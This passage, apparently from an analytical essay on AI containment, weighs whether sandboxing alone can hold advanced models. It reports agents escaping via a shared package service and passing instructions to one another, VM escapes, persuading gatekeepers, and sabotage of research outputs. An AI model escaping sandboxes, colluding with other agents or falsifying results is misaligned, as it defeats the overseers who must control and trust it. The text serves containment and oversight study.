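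Sandboxes that are each sound can also be connected through something they share. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxing, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that the instructions OpenAI's agents left for one another in the package service changed what the recipients did. An operator who tested each sandbox on its own could have missed this connection.

The operator can answer much of this objection by removing what the runs share. If each run gets its own read-only copy of the packages, agents can't use them to pass data to each other. The operator also needs to limit the speed of the remaining physical channels and who can observe them. These measures don't make the first premise strictly true, but bounded damage requires only that whatever leaks is too little to do serious harm. Even a very slow channel may leak an encryption key in a few minutes,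 so the operator should keep such secrets out of the sandbox.

### Flaws in the boundary

Olson points out in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face* that a sandbox is software, written by people and sometimes by AI, and therefore has bugs. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found a critical flaw from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they checked. They saw no reason to think any of these products would contain a system more intelligent than people.

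By 2026, existing models could already find ways out of virtual machines. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. Even seemingly harmless features, such as running with a display, added weaknesses that an agent could exploit. OpenAI also reports that its models found escapes from hardened virtual machines in its own tests.

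Several different layers of containment can hold a system even if none of them is perfect. If a system has an independent 20% chance of getting through each of three layers, it has only a 0.8% chance of getting through all three. But a more capable successor is likely to be better at attacking every layer. If its chance for each one is 80%, it has a 51% chance of getting through all three.

Detection helps because the system has to try things before it finds a flaw. If each attempt has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of setting off at least one. This is why Babcock and colleagues combine layers with tripwires. The second premise then weakens to the claim that the system can't get through before someone notices and stops it. This could be true even if the boundary has flaws. It fails if the system can study the boundary without touching it, or already knows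 a flaw from its training and gets through on the first attempt.

### Readers as a way out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, tested the third premise by role-play. He played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. According to Babcock and colleagues' 2016 paper, he succeeded even though the gatekeepers had a financial incentive to refuse, and others have replicated the result. The exercises were informal, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private. They show that a person can persuade a gatekeeper, but not how often a real AI would persuade trained staff.

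Even without being persuaded by the AI, an employee might release it for ideological reasons, or unknowingly help it escape by doing something that seems unrelated, such as plugging in a device.

An automated search can mostly prevent candidates from misleading people, because nobody needs to talk to them. The evaluator reads a score, and the few people who examine suspicious candidates can be carefully chosen and trained. But candidates can also mislead AI systems. The LLM that proposes new versions may read a candidate's error messages, and AI systems increasingly review the records of other AI systems. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) cites evidence from OpenAI that models will spread hidden instructions that copy themselves from one model to the next, although nobody had yet seen this outside tests.

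The safest reader is a simple program that accepts only a number in a fixed range. A person or an LLM that reads free text has no such protection, so the third premise becomes less plausible as the output gets richer.

### Harm from the output itself

A system can do harm through its work without escaping the sandbox. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes how a model that helps with research could falsify numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. Such sabotage would be easy to miss when there is a lot of work to check, and Transformer reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

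Files can also have effects after they leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that its coding agent could alter a tool in the user's project, which the user's editor might later run without restrictions. Olson mentions similar weaknesses in several coding assistants, where trusted software outside the sandbox ran code the AI had written.

An operator can treat the output as another untrusted candidate and test it in its own sandbox before anyone relies on it. As in screening, the operator can refuse any output for which the available checks are inconclusive. The fourth premise is therefore reasonable for outputs that someone can check thoroughly. It is hardest to defend when people want the system because they can't do or judge the work themselves.

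### The dispute over sandboxing alone

The July incident brought this question into public debate. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regarded it as the first real case of an AI escaping its developers' control. OpenAI concluded in November that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Several security specialists blamed how OpenAI had set up its sandbox. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told TechTarget for *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* that the incident involved "a sandbox with a hole" and apparently no monitoring. He did not think it had challenged traditional ideas about sandboxing. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believed even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped with suitable software around it.

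Some of these critics sell related products. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments where developers and AI agents run code, argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. The technology chief of Modal, which rents out sandboxes, said that its isolation had held and that a customer had left an entrance open to anyone on the internet. Modal has an obvious reason to defend its product, but the statement may still be true.

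OpenAI has an interest in blaming the limits of sandboxing in general rather than its own settings. Olson mentions the cynical view that dramatic escapes also help AI companies by making their models seem extraordinarily powerful.

The facts partly support both sides. Green notes that when OpenAI rebuilt the crashed package service in July, it did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. That was poor maintenance, but the agents had first reached the internet through unknown flaws in the package service, which no checklist of settings would have revealed. Anthropic's incidents fit the configuration argument better, since its models already had internet access and did not need to break out.

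Jen Waltz, a security consultant, told TechTarget that the sandbox had worked as designed but the environment around it had failed. Whether that is right depends partly on how the boundary is defined. If it includes the connected services, then it failed.

The Coder executive tries to make "properly configured" testable. He recommends a scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as network access and credentials, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. A limit scores 1 if the program can ignore it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it. The AI Scientist's time limit, which the system could edit, would score 1. Such ratings would help buyers spot weak designs, but a well-designed layer can still contain an unknown flaw.

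Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that the underlying failure was one of governance, because OpenAI chose to build a model with these abilities, chose how to test it, and deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. Branch wants legally enforceable standards to replace voluntary ones.

Better configuration might well have prevented the July incident, but a well-configured sandbox may not be enough for later models. OpenAI's research environments change constantly, so mistakes in the settings are a permanent risk, and the escapes from hardened virtual machines suggest that careful settings can fail too. Even if OpenAI's critics are right about what went wrong in July, the evidence favours OpenAI's conclusion that it can't rely on sandboxing alone.

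### Which outputs can be checked

An AI with no output would satisfy the third and fourth premises, but nobody would have a reason to run it. Every useful system needs some way to affect the world, and the more it can do so, the harder it is to contain.

By default, the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex blocks network access and lets the agent change files only in the user's workspace, where a few folders are also protected from changes. The agent can still read most of the user's other files, because programming tools depend on software stored all over the machine. Some of those files may contain passwords. OpenAI accepts this risk because stricter limits would break many ordinary tasks.

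The pressure to loosen restrictions grows as systems improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a failure could now do more damage. Anthropic, which sells these agents and so gains from their adoption, argues that the benefits lost by not using them have also grown, and that this favours adoption if the products can be made safe.

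A lower chance of failure doesn't always make up for greater damage. Suppose an agent is worth $1 million a year and has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of damage, an expected loss of $200,000. Its successor is worth $5 million a year and has only a 0.5% chance of failing, but it has wider access, so a failure would cause $2 billion of damage. The successor's expected loss is $10 million, twice what it is worth.

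Checking the output can preserve more of a system's usefulness than simply restricting it. Some work is much easier to check than to do.

| Output | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A sorted list | Confirm the order and that no item has changed | Very little |
| A mathematical proof in a formal language | Run a proof-checking program | Whether the statement is the one people meant to prove |
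| A sorting routine | Test it on hidden lists | Its behaviour on other lists |
| The result of an experiment | Repeat the experiment with separately written code | Other results that the system left out |
| Advice on a difficult decision | Ask independent experts | Mistakes or manipulation that the experts also miss |

The difference between the sorted list and the sorting routine suggests a way to use programs that are not fully trusted. A short program can check a sorted list of 1,000 numbers by comparing the 999 pairs of neighbours and confirming that each number appears as often as it did before sorting. A company could keep the new routine in its sandbox permanently, check every list it returns, and use the old routine whenever a check fails. The new routine could then waste time but could not pass on a wrongly sorted list, even if it behaved well in every test and badly afterwards.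 The company would lose some of the speed the search had gained.

No such check exists for much of the work that people most want from advanced AI, such as research plans or large software systems. The operator can break some of this work into parts that are easier to check, for example by asking for a proof along with each program. For the rest, a person has to decide whether to act on an output whose quality nobody can check beforehand, and the sandbox does not affect that decision.
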